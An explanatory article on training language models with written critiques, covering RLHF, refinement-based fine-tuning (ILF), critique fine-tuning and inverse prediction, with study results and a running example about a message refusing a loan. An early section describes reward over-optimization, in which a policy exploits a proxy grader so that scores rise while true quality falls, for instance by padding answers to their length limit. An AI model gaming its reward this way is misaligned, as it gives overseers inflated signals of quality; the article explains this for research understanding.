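# Teaching AI models human values by training on written critiques

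## What a written critique tells a model that a rating does not

Training on written critiques is a family of methods for changing how an AI language model behaves. A person, or sometimes another model, writes what is good about one of the model's answers, what is wrong with it, and how to improve it, and developers use these comments to train the model. Researchers also call such a comment language feedback, and its writer the critic. More commonly, developers ask people only which of two answers they prefer and train the model on those choices. Choices are quick to collect and easy to turn into numbers, but they don't include reasons, so the model has to learn qualities like honesty or tact from the pattern of choices alone.

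Suppose a woman asks a model to write a message telling her brother that she won't lend him money. The model writes a warm message with an invented excuse, such as a repair bill that emptied her savings. The critic writes, "Kind, but it gets there by a lie." Someone who only rated the message would have had to reduce that judgment to a thumbs-down or a middling score.

### Training on choices and scores

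A language model generates text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model can therefore be described as a policy, a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, and in its simplest form it raises the probability of chosen example texts. For example, fine-tuning on honest refusals makes honest refusals more likely.

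Comparison feedback is a judgment that one of two answers is better, without a reason. A scalar reward is a single number scoring an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns comparisons into rewards. People compare many pairs of answers, and developers fit a separate reward model to their choices. They usually model the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B as $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The policy, which is the model being trained, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that also penalizes the policy more the further it drifts from a reference model.

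The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for the people whose judgment matters. Early in training, answers with high proxy scores tend to be good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that hard training then pushes the policy towards unusual answers, which were rare in the reward model's training data. This can lead to over-optimization, where proxy scores rise while true quality falls.

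*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model that can produce three answers, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces them 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. A proxy scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because it mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the worst answer has a lot of. The proxy looks sound on ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But training the model to always give the top-scoring answer raises the average proxy score from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40.

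In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 calls to the grader while the true reward stayed near zero. Training had pushed the answers to their length limit, and their quality did not improve, though it did not collapse either. Some flawed proxies do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a grader that adds the same constant to every score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly. Errors cause harm when they favour something that training can produce more of, as when a grader mistakes a smooth excuse for tact.

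### What the number leaves out

Suppose the critic compares two drafts of the message to the brother and picks B. Draft A is the warm one with the invented excuse, and Draft B tells the truth in two curt lines. The drafts differ in honesty, but also in length, warmth and how much they reveal about the woman's finances, and any of these differences could explain the choice. A model trained on that choice may become blunter rather than more honest. If the critic had picked A for its kindness, training would have rewarded the lie. Comparisons over many messages can narrow down the explanation, since honesty and curtness do not always occur together, but nothing guarantees that the comparisons people make will distinguish the two.

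A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the outcome is predictable: if people pick the curt answer nine times in ten, each choice carries about 0.47 bits on average. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a signal of this size "unreasonably uninformative" in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A score from one to five can carry up to 2.3 bits, and a score with ten decimal places far more, but neither gives the reason for the score. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the reasons behind a preference, along with its strength, among the things that comparisons omit.

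Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, illustrate this with two comments, one calling an answer correct but wordy and the other calling an answer short but full of typing errors. Both may receive a reward of 0.8, so the policy gets the same number for an answer that needs cutting as for one that needs proofreading. Two critiques of the message to the brother, "Kind, but it gets there by a lie" and "Honest, but it will hurt him", could also easily earn equal scores, though the first calls for more honesty and the second for more kindness. Luo and colleagues add that real feedback is often mixed or unsure ("I'm not sure, maybe try again?"), so any number someone assigns to it is somewhat arbitrary.

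In eight words, the critic identifies the fault as dishonesty and locates it in the excuse, a lie told to make the message kind. A score can't convey this. The critic only implies the remedy. The natural reading is that the woman should keep the warmth and drop the excuse, but the critic doesn't say whether she should then give her real reason or no reason at all.

In a demonstration, the critic writes the whole message herself and the model imitates it. This is the fullest kind of feedback and takes the most effort, but one good message does not show which of its features made it good. Song and colleagues put critiques in the middle, more informative than a scalar reward and less effort than a demonstration. One person can supply all three. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), people talking with a chatbot marked each reply as satisfactory or not, described in their own words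 what was wrong with the bad ones, and in some cases wrote a better reply.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much each layer of a critique adds. They had a model insert errors into good answers to questions about software, mathematics and logic by swapping cause and effect, dropping a crucial detail, replacing one name with another or reversing a condition. A larger and a smaller model then tried to repair the answers with different amounts of help.

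| Comment on the answer | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Every layer helped. The larger model gained fewer points, but it also had fewer failures to repair. Compared with working unaided, the full comment cut failures by 68 per cent for the larger model and 62 per cent for the smaller. The comment probably matters more for values than for planted slips, though the experiment did not test this. A model can often find a reversed condition by rereading, but rereading will not reveal whether this woman minds a white lie to her brother.

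The comments may also have carried something the models lacked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where the larger model fixed the error only when given the comment, and had a strong judge model compare the two attempts. The judge preferred the corrected one just 54.6 per cent of the time.

A verdict without an explanation can even make a model's work worse. *CriticGEC* (2026) tests critics on Chinese grammar correction. On one test set, full critiques raised the correcting model's F0.5 score from 19.03 to 46.44. F0.5 combines the share of real errors caught with the share of corrections that were right, and gives more weight to the second. When the critic could write only "Incorrect; please try again", the model caught slightly more errors but also spoiled a good deal of correct text. A model given only a thumbs-down on the message to the brother might likewise take out the warmth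 and leave the excuse.

### Longer is not the same as more informative

More text does not necessarily carry more information about what the critic values. In *CriticGEC*, critiques from a model not specially trained for the task led to worse corrections than no critique. Human critics fall short too. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) classes more than half of the critiques in earlier collections as non-constructive, meaning they do not contain enough to improve the answer. In one summarization set from OpenAI, the share was over 47 per cent. A typical example is "Describe him more", which says that detail is missing but not which detail to add.

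A critique's length is a poor guide to how useful it is. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic model comments on web pages and another model repairs them. The repaired pages scored 38.5 after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest, but this pattern was clear under only one of the critic's training objectives and was weaker or absent under the others. Nobody controlled the length, so differences in page difficulty may also explain part of it. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) makes a more useful distinction between the core of a comment (the score, the main issue and the main recommendation) and secondary detail that an editor can remove. Three paragraphs on the rhythm and punctuation of the message to the brother would all be secondary detail if they never mentioned the lie.

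How much a critique helps also depends on the model that receives it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) reports that larger models follow identical critiques more faithfully than smaller ones and improve more. A true comment can be too abstract for a model to act on. For example, "It gets there by a lie" helps only if the model can tell which sentence is the lie.

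### Values, preferences and intentions

Writers on AI often use "preference", "intention" and "value" interchangeably. A preference is what someone picks, or would pick, from the options in front of her. An intention is what she is trying to get done. A value is a standard by which she judges her own choices and aims, and which she may hold to even when it is to her disadvantage. Suppose a woman is choosing between drafts of a message refusing her brother a loan. She may prefer draft A tonight because it is easier to send. Draft A also serves her intention well, which is to refuse without starting a quarrel, but it still fails by her own standard if she values honesty with him.

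Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed how 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values treated the idea of values. They found that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. These figures deserve some caution, because the survey began from four much-cited papers, including founding works of RLHF, and followed the papers that cited them up to 2024, so it was almost bound to find a literature built on preference data. The annotators also agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined "value". Even so, the habit of substituting preferences for values is plainly common, and it matters in practice. A developer who measures success by how often people pick the new model's answers has measured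 preferences, and draft A might win on that measure.

Asking for critiques does not remove the problem, since people put preferences into words too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. That objection is a good reason to change only that user's recipe. When they had a model sort comments from real conversations, it classified only 47.9 per cent as feedback that should apply to all future users who ask the same question. In the remark about the lie, the critic at least appeals to a standard that applies beyond one message, but how broadly it applies is unclear. The critic may object to every lie, to lies within a family, or only to an excuse that the brother could easily check.

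### From dialogue learning to four uses of a critique

Models were learning from teachers' written feedback before today's chatbots existed. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, trained a small question-answering model to predict a teacher's reply to each answer. The teacher gave no rewards, only text, which included the right answer whenever the model was wrong. The model reached 98 to 100 per cent accuracy on simple stories. A method that imitated only rewarded answers had none to imitate, and scored 20 to 29 per cent. Predicting the teacher's replies worked because a model can't reliably predict "Yes, that's right!" without knowing the right answer. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, replaced the scripted teacher with paid workers, who commented on 10,000 answers about films. Learning from rewards alone gave 37.5 per cent accuracy,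 learning from text alone 35.8, and learning from both 44.1. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that asked "What should I have said instead?" whenever its partner seemed dissatisfied, and learned to predict the reply. With the smallest initial training set tested, this raised its accuracy at choosing the right response from 30.3 to 37.8 per cent, and to 39.7 when it also imitated what satisfied partners had said.

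Later methods differ mainly in what they do with the critic's words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders them by how much of the wording they keep, from training that uses the full comment to training that reduces it to a number. For someone choosing a method, it is more helpful to group them by which of four purposes the critique serves.

- It can guide a rewrite. The model revises the message to the brother so that it stays kind and drops the excuse, and developers fine-tune the model on the revision.
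- It can serve as text to predict or to answer under. The model learns to foresee the remark about the lie, or to produce the kind of answer that would receive a stated critique, which is the approach of Luo and colleagues.
- It can supply context to distil. The model answers well with the critique in view, and training then teaches it to give that answer without the critique, as in one of the methods of Song and colleagues.
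- It can train a grader. The grader learns to spot invented excuses in messages that no critic has read, and its scores then train the policy. This saves the critics a great deal of work, but the policy is back to learning from a number, and over-optimization is a danger again.

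## Rewriting answers to meet a critique and training on the rewrites

A model that reads a critique of its answer can often write a better answer straight away. To make the improvement last, developers can train the model on the better version. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this method Imitation learning from Language Feedback, or ILF, and the better version a refinement. One round goes like this:

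1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A critic comments on the answer.
3. A refining model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes several refinements. The policy can do this itself if it is capable enough.
4. A selector scores the refinements and picks the best.
5. Developers fine-tune the policy on the prompt followed by the chosen refinement. They leave out the first answer and the critique.

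The next round starts with new answers from the fine-tuned policy. Since the training examples in step 5 contain no critique, the policy learns to give the refined answer on the first attempt, and people who use it don't need a critic. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, includes the same step but has a model write the critiques.

Suppose the critic's comment on the model's message to the brother is "Kind, but it gets there by a lie", and the refining model writes five new versions. The scores below are invented.

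| Refinement | Selector's score |
|---|---|
| "I'm not going to lend you the money. I'm sorry, I know it's a hard month. Can I help you go through the bills?" | 0.83 |
| "Money is tight for me just now. I'm sorry, I know it's a hard month." | 0.74 |
| "No, I won't lend you money." | 0.62 |
| "I had a small repair bill, so I can't spare anything. Thinking of you." | 0.21 |
| The original message with a warmer ending | 0.12 |

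The top refinement is still warm but no longer contains the lie. The runner-up replaces the repair bill with a vaguer excuse, which is still a lie because the woman has the money. A selector could easily miss that. Developers would fine-tune the policy on the top refinement and discard the other four.

### The objective behind the procedure

Scheurer and colleagues derive this recipe from an explicit goal. Let $R(x, y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The ideal policy would give each answer a probability that rises with its quality:

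$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\beta R(x, y))$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly an answer's quality affects its probability. At $\beta = 0$ all answers are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on the best ones.

Training should bring the policy $\pi$ close to $p^*$. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree. Training changes only $\pi$, so closing the gap means maximizing

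$$\sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning on answers drawn from $p^*$. Unfortunately nobody can draw from $p^*$, since that would require scoring every possible answer. The standard way round this is importance sampling, which draws answers from some easier distribution $q$ and gives each one the weight $p^*/q$ to correct for the substitution. It works well when $q$ already resembles $p^*$, and this is where critiques help. In ILF, $q$ is the whole process of answering, criticizing and refining:

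$$q(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\, c} \pi(y_0 \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y_0)\; \pi_{\text{refine}}(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)$$

Here $y_0$ is the first answer, $c$ the critique and $y_1$ the refinement. If the critique is good, refinements should on average be better than first answers, so fewer samples go to waste.

The weights also need a value for $R$. Scheurer and colleagues get one by asking a model a question such as "Does this new summary incorporate the feedback provided? Answer Yes or No." They take the probability of a yes as a share of the two permitted answers:

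$$R = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The score is an average over five versions of the question because models are sensitive to wording. $R$ originally stood for the quality of an answer, but here it measures only how well the answer meets one comment. If the refining model removes a lie, as the comment asked, but adds an insult, the selector could still correctly answer yes.

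Two simplifications then reduce all this to plain fine-tuning. The first concerns $q(y_1 \mid x)$. Computing it would mean summing over every first answer and every critique anyone might write, so Scheurer and colleagues treat it as constant, on the grounds that good critiques make the refinements about equally good. The weight of refinement $i$ then depends only on its score:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

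With $\beta = 5$, the five messages to the brother get weights of 0.49, 0.31, 0.17, 0.02 and 0.01. Suppose the refining model is three times as likely to write the evasive "Money is tight" as the honest refusal. Proper importance weights would correct for this by cutting the evasive message's weight to a third, relative to the honest one. Treating $q$ as constant removes this correction, so the refining model's tendencies pass into the training data.

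The second simplification lets $\beta$ go to infinity. At $\beta = 50$ the top refinement already has 99 per cent of the weight, and in the limit it has all the weight. Training then maximizes $\log \pi(y_1^* \mid x)$, where $y_1^*$ is the refinement with the highest score.

Taking $\beta$ to infinity makes the method simple, but it also makes it rely heavily on the selector. If the selector had swapped the top two scores, the policy would have trained only on the vaguer lie, whereas with $\beta = 5$ the honest message would have kept about a third of the weight. The limit also weakens one advantage that Scheurer and colleagues see in ILF. They argue that reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest reward, while ILF fits a whole distribution and so leaves the policy with a variety of good answers. With $\beta$ at infinity, the target distribution contains only the best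 answer to each prompt (or several, if they tie).

### A hundred critiques from researchers, then thousands from hired annotators

The method first appeared in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), a small study in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 summarized 100 posts from the discussion site Reddit and the researchers wrote the critiques themselves. The model produced 20 refinements for each summary. The researchers picked the one most similar to the critique by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. After fine-tuning on the 100 chosen refinements, GPT-3 apparently summarized about as well as people, since evaluators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on the unrefined summaries gave 44 per cent.

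For the 2023 study, the team hired 31 annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI and collected critiques of summaries of 5,000 posts. For each post, an annotator saw three machine-written summaries, chose the better of two, criticized the third, and wrote an ideal summary. Annotators were asked to name the most important fault as briefly as possible, but could otherwise write the critique in any form. In 92 per cent of cases, the annotator reported that the critique covered every important fault. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost about $40,000.

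On average, a comparison took 62 seconds, a critique 183 and an ideal summary 196. Critiques took only 13 seconds less than ideal summaries, although they are supposed to be quicker to write than demonstrations. The ideal summaries were short, at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and reading the post probably took most of the time in both tasks. The difference could be much larger with longer answers.

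The strong result from 2022 did not recur. With 100 of the new critiques, ILF produced summaries that beat human-written ones 19.6 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on 100 unrefined summaries gave the same figure. FeedME, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that had written those unrefined summaries, reached 20.8 per cent with no further training.

Some of the fall from 51 per cent comes from comparing the models' output with better summaries. The annotators' ideal summaries beat the Reddit users' own 72 per cent of the time, so any model would have scored lower against them. This change can't explain why ILF lost its lead over fine-tuning on unrefined summaries, since both methods were scored against the same summaries.

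The critiques are a likelier cause. In 2022 the instructions required each critique to mention how to improve the summary, so critiques often described what a good summary would contain, and choosing the refinement closest to the critique worked. The hired annotators could name a fault without saying how to fix it. On their critiques, the refinement that the embedding picked beat a randomly chosen one 48.3 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. For example, with the message to the brother, the refinement closest in meaning to "Kind, but it gets there by a lie" might well be one that talks about lying.

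The 2022 and 2023 tests differed in other ways too. In 2022 the researchers both wrote the critiques and judged the final summaries, and they tested on only 100 posts, which left a standard error of 5 points on the headline figure. The 2023 test used 698 posts and independent evaluators. The prompts and training settings also changed. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Anyone planning to collect critiques would be safest piloting the method with the people who will write them.

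### What 5,000 critiques achieved

ILF needs a model that can act on a critique, and few models could do this in 2023. Scheurer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models by giving them sentences full of insults and telling them to remove up to three particular words and leave the rest unchanged. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time. The next largest, with 6.7 billion, managed 8.2 per cent, and the two smallest under 2 per cent. The researchers therefore used only the 175-billion-parameter models for summaries.

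FeedME wrote the first summaries and five refinements of each, and also selected among the refinements. OpenAI did not allow customers to fine-tune FeedME, so the team fine-tuned the original GPT-3 instead. Evaluators then ranked the resulting summaries alongside human-written ones. The win rates below count a tie as half a win. They come from two evaluations with different sets of competing summaries, so only rates in the same column are comparable.

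| Source of the summaries | Win rate against human summaries, first evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's unrefined summaries | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| FeedME with comparison feedback, best of 64 | – | 45.1% |
| ILF with comparison feedback, best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

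ILF beat training on human summaries by only 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 in the second. With standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points on each figure, it is safer to call this a tie. A tie is still notable because the human summaries were much better than the refinements.

Comparison feedback did better than either. The researchers trained a reward model on the annotators' 5,000 choices, had FeedME write 64 summaries of each post, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This is a simpler substitute for RLHF, but unlike ILF, it requires 64 attempts for every summary a user sees. However, comparisons took annotators a third of the time.

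Applying the same best-of-64 selection to the ILF model's summaries raised the win rate to 50.8 per cent, level with the human writers. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that critiques and comparisons teach partly different things. That may be right, but they didn't try the selection on a model trained on human summaries. That model tied with ILF on single summaries, so it might have gained just as much.

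ILF's win rate rose steadily from 19.6 to 31.3 per cent as the number of critiques increased from 100 to 1,000 to 5,000. Over the same range, the win rate from training on unrefined summaries, which uses no critiques, rose from 19.6 to 27.3 per cent. So about two thirds of ILF's gain would have come from more examples of any kind, and the advantage from critiques and refinement together grew from nothing to 4 points.

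Repeating the procedure gave mixed results. The researchers ran up to three rounds with 100 critiques each and compared the outcome with a single round using the same total number of critiques. Three rounds of continued fine-tuning did no better than the single round, with a win rate of 50.9 per cent against it. When they pooled the refinements from all three rounds and trained a fresh copy of GPT-3 on them, the win rate rose to 55.6 per cent. They suspect that continued fine-tuning makes a model forget earlier rounds, but this doesn't explain why a fresh copy trained on two rounds did no better than the single-round model.

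### How much the critique itself contributed

A refinement can be better than the original answer even if the critique didn't help, because a model may improve an answer when simply asked to. Scheurer and colleagues tested this on 500 further posts. Evaluators judged whether each new summary was better than the original and whether it fixed the fault described in the critique.

| New summary | Beat the original | Fixed the main fault |
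|---|---|---|
| Refined without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refined with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refined with a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by the annotator | 83.2% | 74.0% |

An even contest would give 50 per cent in the middle column. The full method gained 19.1 points over that, and almost half of the gain (9.4 points) came from telling the model to improve the summary without telling it how. The critique added 4.5 points and selection another 5.2. Selection also relies on the critique, so some of the 5.2 points are due to the critique, but measuring how many would require a test of selection among refinements written without one.

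The right-hand column gives better evidence that the model used the critique, because the model fixed the named fault much more often when it could see the critique. Even the selected refinements, though, left that fault in place 42.6 per cent of the time. If the same rate held for the message to the brother, more than two in five training examples would still contain a lie, and fine-tuning would make the model more likely to tell those lies. The annotators' 74 per cent is a generous benchmark, since the person writing the ideal summary had just written the critique.

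The selector was one weak point. Its choice beat a random refinement only 56 per cent of the time, while picking the longest refinement scored 65 per cent and a reward model trained on the 5,000 comparisons scored 63.3. Length suited this task because 77 per cent of the critiques were about missing information, and the original summaries averaged 29 tokens out of a permitted 48. A model that had learned only to write longer summaries would have addressed many of these critiques. Length may be a worse guide for the reply to the brother, because the longest version could just have the most elaborate excuse.

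### Programs, where tests can do the selecting

When the task is writing computer programs, tests can select the refinements, which largely removes the problem of the unreliable selector. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied ILF to MBPP, a collection of 974 beginner-level Python tasks. Each task comes with three unit tests, small checks that a program returns the right output. A refinement entered the training data only if it passed all three.

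The policy was CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues collected critiques only for tasks it had failed in all 30 attempts. Annotators chose a failed program that looked easy to repair, explained in words what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired it with as few changes as possible. Each annotation cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average.

At first the model could hardly use the critiques. Given a program and its critique, it produced a working repair within ten attempts 13.8 per cent of the time. The critiques did help, because the figure fell to 4 per cent when they were shuffled so that each program came with a comment on a different one. Chen and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the model to refine programs, using 44 of the annotators' critiques and repairs. On 128 new tasks, this copy succeeded within ten attempts 47 per cent of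 the time. It was smaller than the GPT-3 model that had failed at removing words, so training can help a model act on critiques without making it larger. Over 30 attempts, the trained copy solved 78 of the 128 tasks, and Chen and colleagues trained the policy on one working program from each.

| Further training of CodeGen-Mono | Correct at first attempt | Correct within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
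| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Refinements with critiques and repairs by InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |
| Annotators' repaired programs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements with human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

The test had only 100 tasks, so the 3-point lead over the annotators' repairs means little. The 14-point lead over MBPP's own solutions is more convincing, and it took just 78 training programs.

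InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that replaced the human critics in one comparison, wrote noticeably worse critiques. In samples of 50 from each source, the human critiques addressed an average of 1.8 bugs and the model's addressed 1.1. InstructGPT suggested no corrections in 14 per cent of its critiques, though every program had failed its tests. It also wrote the refinements in that comparison, so its critiques may not fully explain the poor result. But when Chen and colleagues kept the human critiques and used the newer models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the refinements, the policy still reached 34 and 32 per cent at the first attempt. This suggests that the choice of refining model mattered less than the choice of critic, at least once the refining model was reasonably good. These results come from old models, and Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and machine critics to narrow.

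The trained refining model produced a working program less often when a critique covered more bugs. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting critiques that cover many bugs and giving them to the model one step at a time.

### Why a model's own rewrites make good training data

In both studies, a model learned at least as much from corrected versions of machine-written answers as from texts that people wrote from scratch. The usual explanation is that the corrected versions are closer to what the model would have written anyway. Chen and colleagues found that CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability to more of MBPP's own solutions than of the refinements. GPT-3 likewise assigned higher probability to the refined summaries than to the human ones. If this explanation is right, a refinement mainly teaches the model to correct the fault, whereas a human text also teaches it many incidental habits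 of style.

Scheurer and colleagues measured how far each fine-tuned GPT-3 had moved from the original, and the one trained on refinements had moved furthest, with a KL divergence of 1.10 against 0.55 for the one trained on human summaries. They had expected the opposite, since training on refinements should change a model less if refinements are closer to its existing behaviour. They measured this on text the models generated without any prompt, which may not reflect how much their summaries changed, but the explanation that refinements are closer to existing behaviour remains unproven. Later methods have also done better than ILF's fine-tuning on accepted rewrites.

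### What summaries and programs cannot settle about values

A program either passes its tests or fails them. A summary is harder to judge, but it can be checked against the post, and most of the annotators' critiques were about something in the post that the summary had left out. Even so, when several annotators chose between the same pairs of summaries, they agreed only 70 per cent of the time. The message to the brother has neither tests nor a source text to check it against. Another critic might find the invented excuse decent, and the selector can't settle the disagreement, because it checks only whether the refinement meets the critique that the first critic wrote.

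The word-removal task involved insults, but it didn't test values either. The instruction named the words to delete, so the model never had to decide what was offensive. A critique like "this is demeaning" would be much harder for the model to act on.

Another difficulty is that the last step of ILF, fine-tuning, leaves out the critique, which contains the reason for the change. The policy trains only on the request for a message to a brother and on a good reply. It might learn to be honest, but it might also learn to avoid mentioning repairs or to offer help with bills.

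Scheurer and colleagues also trained GPT-3 to write a critique of a given summary and then the refinement, so that the training included the reason for each change. This model won 26.1 per cent of its comparisons with human summaries, against 36 per cent for ordinary ILF in the same evaluation. They attributed the drop to the difficulty of learning both tasks at once, and thought a larger dataset or better settings might reverse it.

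Neither study tested whether a lesson carried over to a different kind of task. One tested its summarizing models on new Reddit posts, and the other tested its programming model on new MBPP problems. When the lesson is a value, carrying over to other tasks is the result that matters most, since a critic who objects to a lie in a message to a brother presumably also wants the model to be honest in a job reference.

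The values the policy learns also depend on a small number of people. Thirty-one annotators criticized 5,000 summaries, and they were probably as good as anyone at noticing when a summary left out a detail of someone's post. But Chen and colleagues warn that models trained on a small group's work may absorb that group's moral and political biases, and that repeated rounds of training may amplify them. If most of the 31 annotators thought a white lie to a brother was harmless, few would have criticized the excuse, and ILF would have had no refinement to learn from.

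## Training a model to predict critiques or to produce answers that fit them

ILF discards the critique before fine-tuning. Other methods keep it in the training text, so the model learns either to write the critique or to write an answer that the critique would fit. Luo and colleagues compare both with ordinary fine-tuning, using three ideas from reinforcement learning. In behaviour cloning, a learner copies an action. In forward prediction, it learns to predict the result of an action, and in inverse prediction, it learns to predict which action led to a given result. For a language model, the action is the answer and the result is the critique.

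Suppose developers have the woman's request, the model's message to her brother and the critic's comment. They can train on these in three ways.

| What the model imitates | Text it reads | Text it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| The answer (behaviour cloning) | The woman's request | "I wish I could help, but a repair bill has emptied my savings." |
| The critique, given the answer (forward prediction) | The request and the message about the repair bill | "Kind, but it gets there by a lie." |
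| The answer, given the critique (inverse prediction) | "Kind, but it gets there by a lie", then the request | "I wish I could help, but a repair bill has emptied my savings." |

If a training answer contains a lie, behaviour cloning teaches the model to lie, so developers who use it have to pick good answers. Inverse prediction also teaches the model to lie, but only when the prompt includes a comment that the answer is dishonest. When the model is in use, developers put a different comment in the prompt, such as "Kind and honest", and hope the model writes an answer that fits it.

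The same critique therefore has opposite effects in ILF and in inverse prediction. Given the critique "it gets there by a lie", ILF's refining model treats it as a complaint about an earlier draft and removes the lie. A model trained by inverse prediction adds a lie, because it treats the critique as a description of the message it is about to write, or a goal in the terms of *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

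### Learning to write the critique

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested forward prediction on 50,000 questions from educational websites, about two thirds of them mathematical. Each question came with an existing answer, often a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-4o explained whether the answer was correct and ended with a verdict of right or wrong. One answer, for example, credited mitosis with producing eggs and sperm, and GPT-4o pointed out that meiosis does this. The model then read the question $x$ and the answer $y$ and learned to write the critique $c$, by minimizing

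$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

Afterwards the model answered questions without any critique. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two open Qwen models with 7 billion parameters each.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 36.8% | 50.4% |
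| GPT-4o's critiques | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Both models scored higher after training on GPT-4o's critiques than after training on its answers. Length does not explain the difference, since the mathematical model still scored 55.2 per cent when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary training answers. The critiques did not have to be very accurate either. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 and found errors in about a fifth, including missed mistakes and harsh judgments of correct answers.

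It is not obvious why practice at reviewing solutions should help a model solve problems. Part of the reason may be that predicting a verdict requires knowing the answer, as in Weston's early experiments. The critiques may also help by including worked solutions. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, a follow-up by Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), instructed the critics to supply the correct solution whenever an answer was wrong. But worked solutions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's own answers were almost entirely worked solutions, and training on them helped less.

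The follow-up suggests that critiques mostly draw out ability the model already has. It used a single problem, about wind pressure on a sail. Ten models wrote 100 solutions, seven stronger models criticized them, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 600 of the critiques. On a slightly different set of tests, its average rose from 27.3 to 42.2 per cent, while training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered it to 22.9. A more careful measurement puts the starting point at 32.2, so the true gain may be nearer 10 points than 15. Even a 10-point gain is too large to come from the mathematics in one problem. Variety in the mistakes seems to help, because the score reached only about 38 when all the solutions came from one model. Results were mixed for models that were already strong at reasoning, perhaps because they had less ability left to draw out.

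If values work the same way, predicting critiques about lies could make a model more honest without teaching it anything new about honesty. Neither study tested this, and one result is a reason for caution. When Wang, Yue and Chen had the trained model check its own solutions and try again, its accuracy on one test fell from 78.8 to 77.9 per cent, even with the better of two checking methods. In one case the model correctly counted 16 ways to pair four bowls with four glasses, then said its reasoning was wrong. Similarly, a model that can predict the critique "it gets there by a lie" for someone else's message may not notice a lie in its own.

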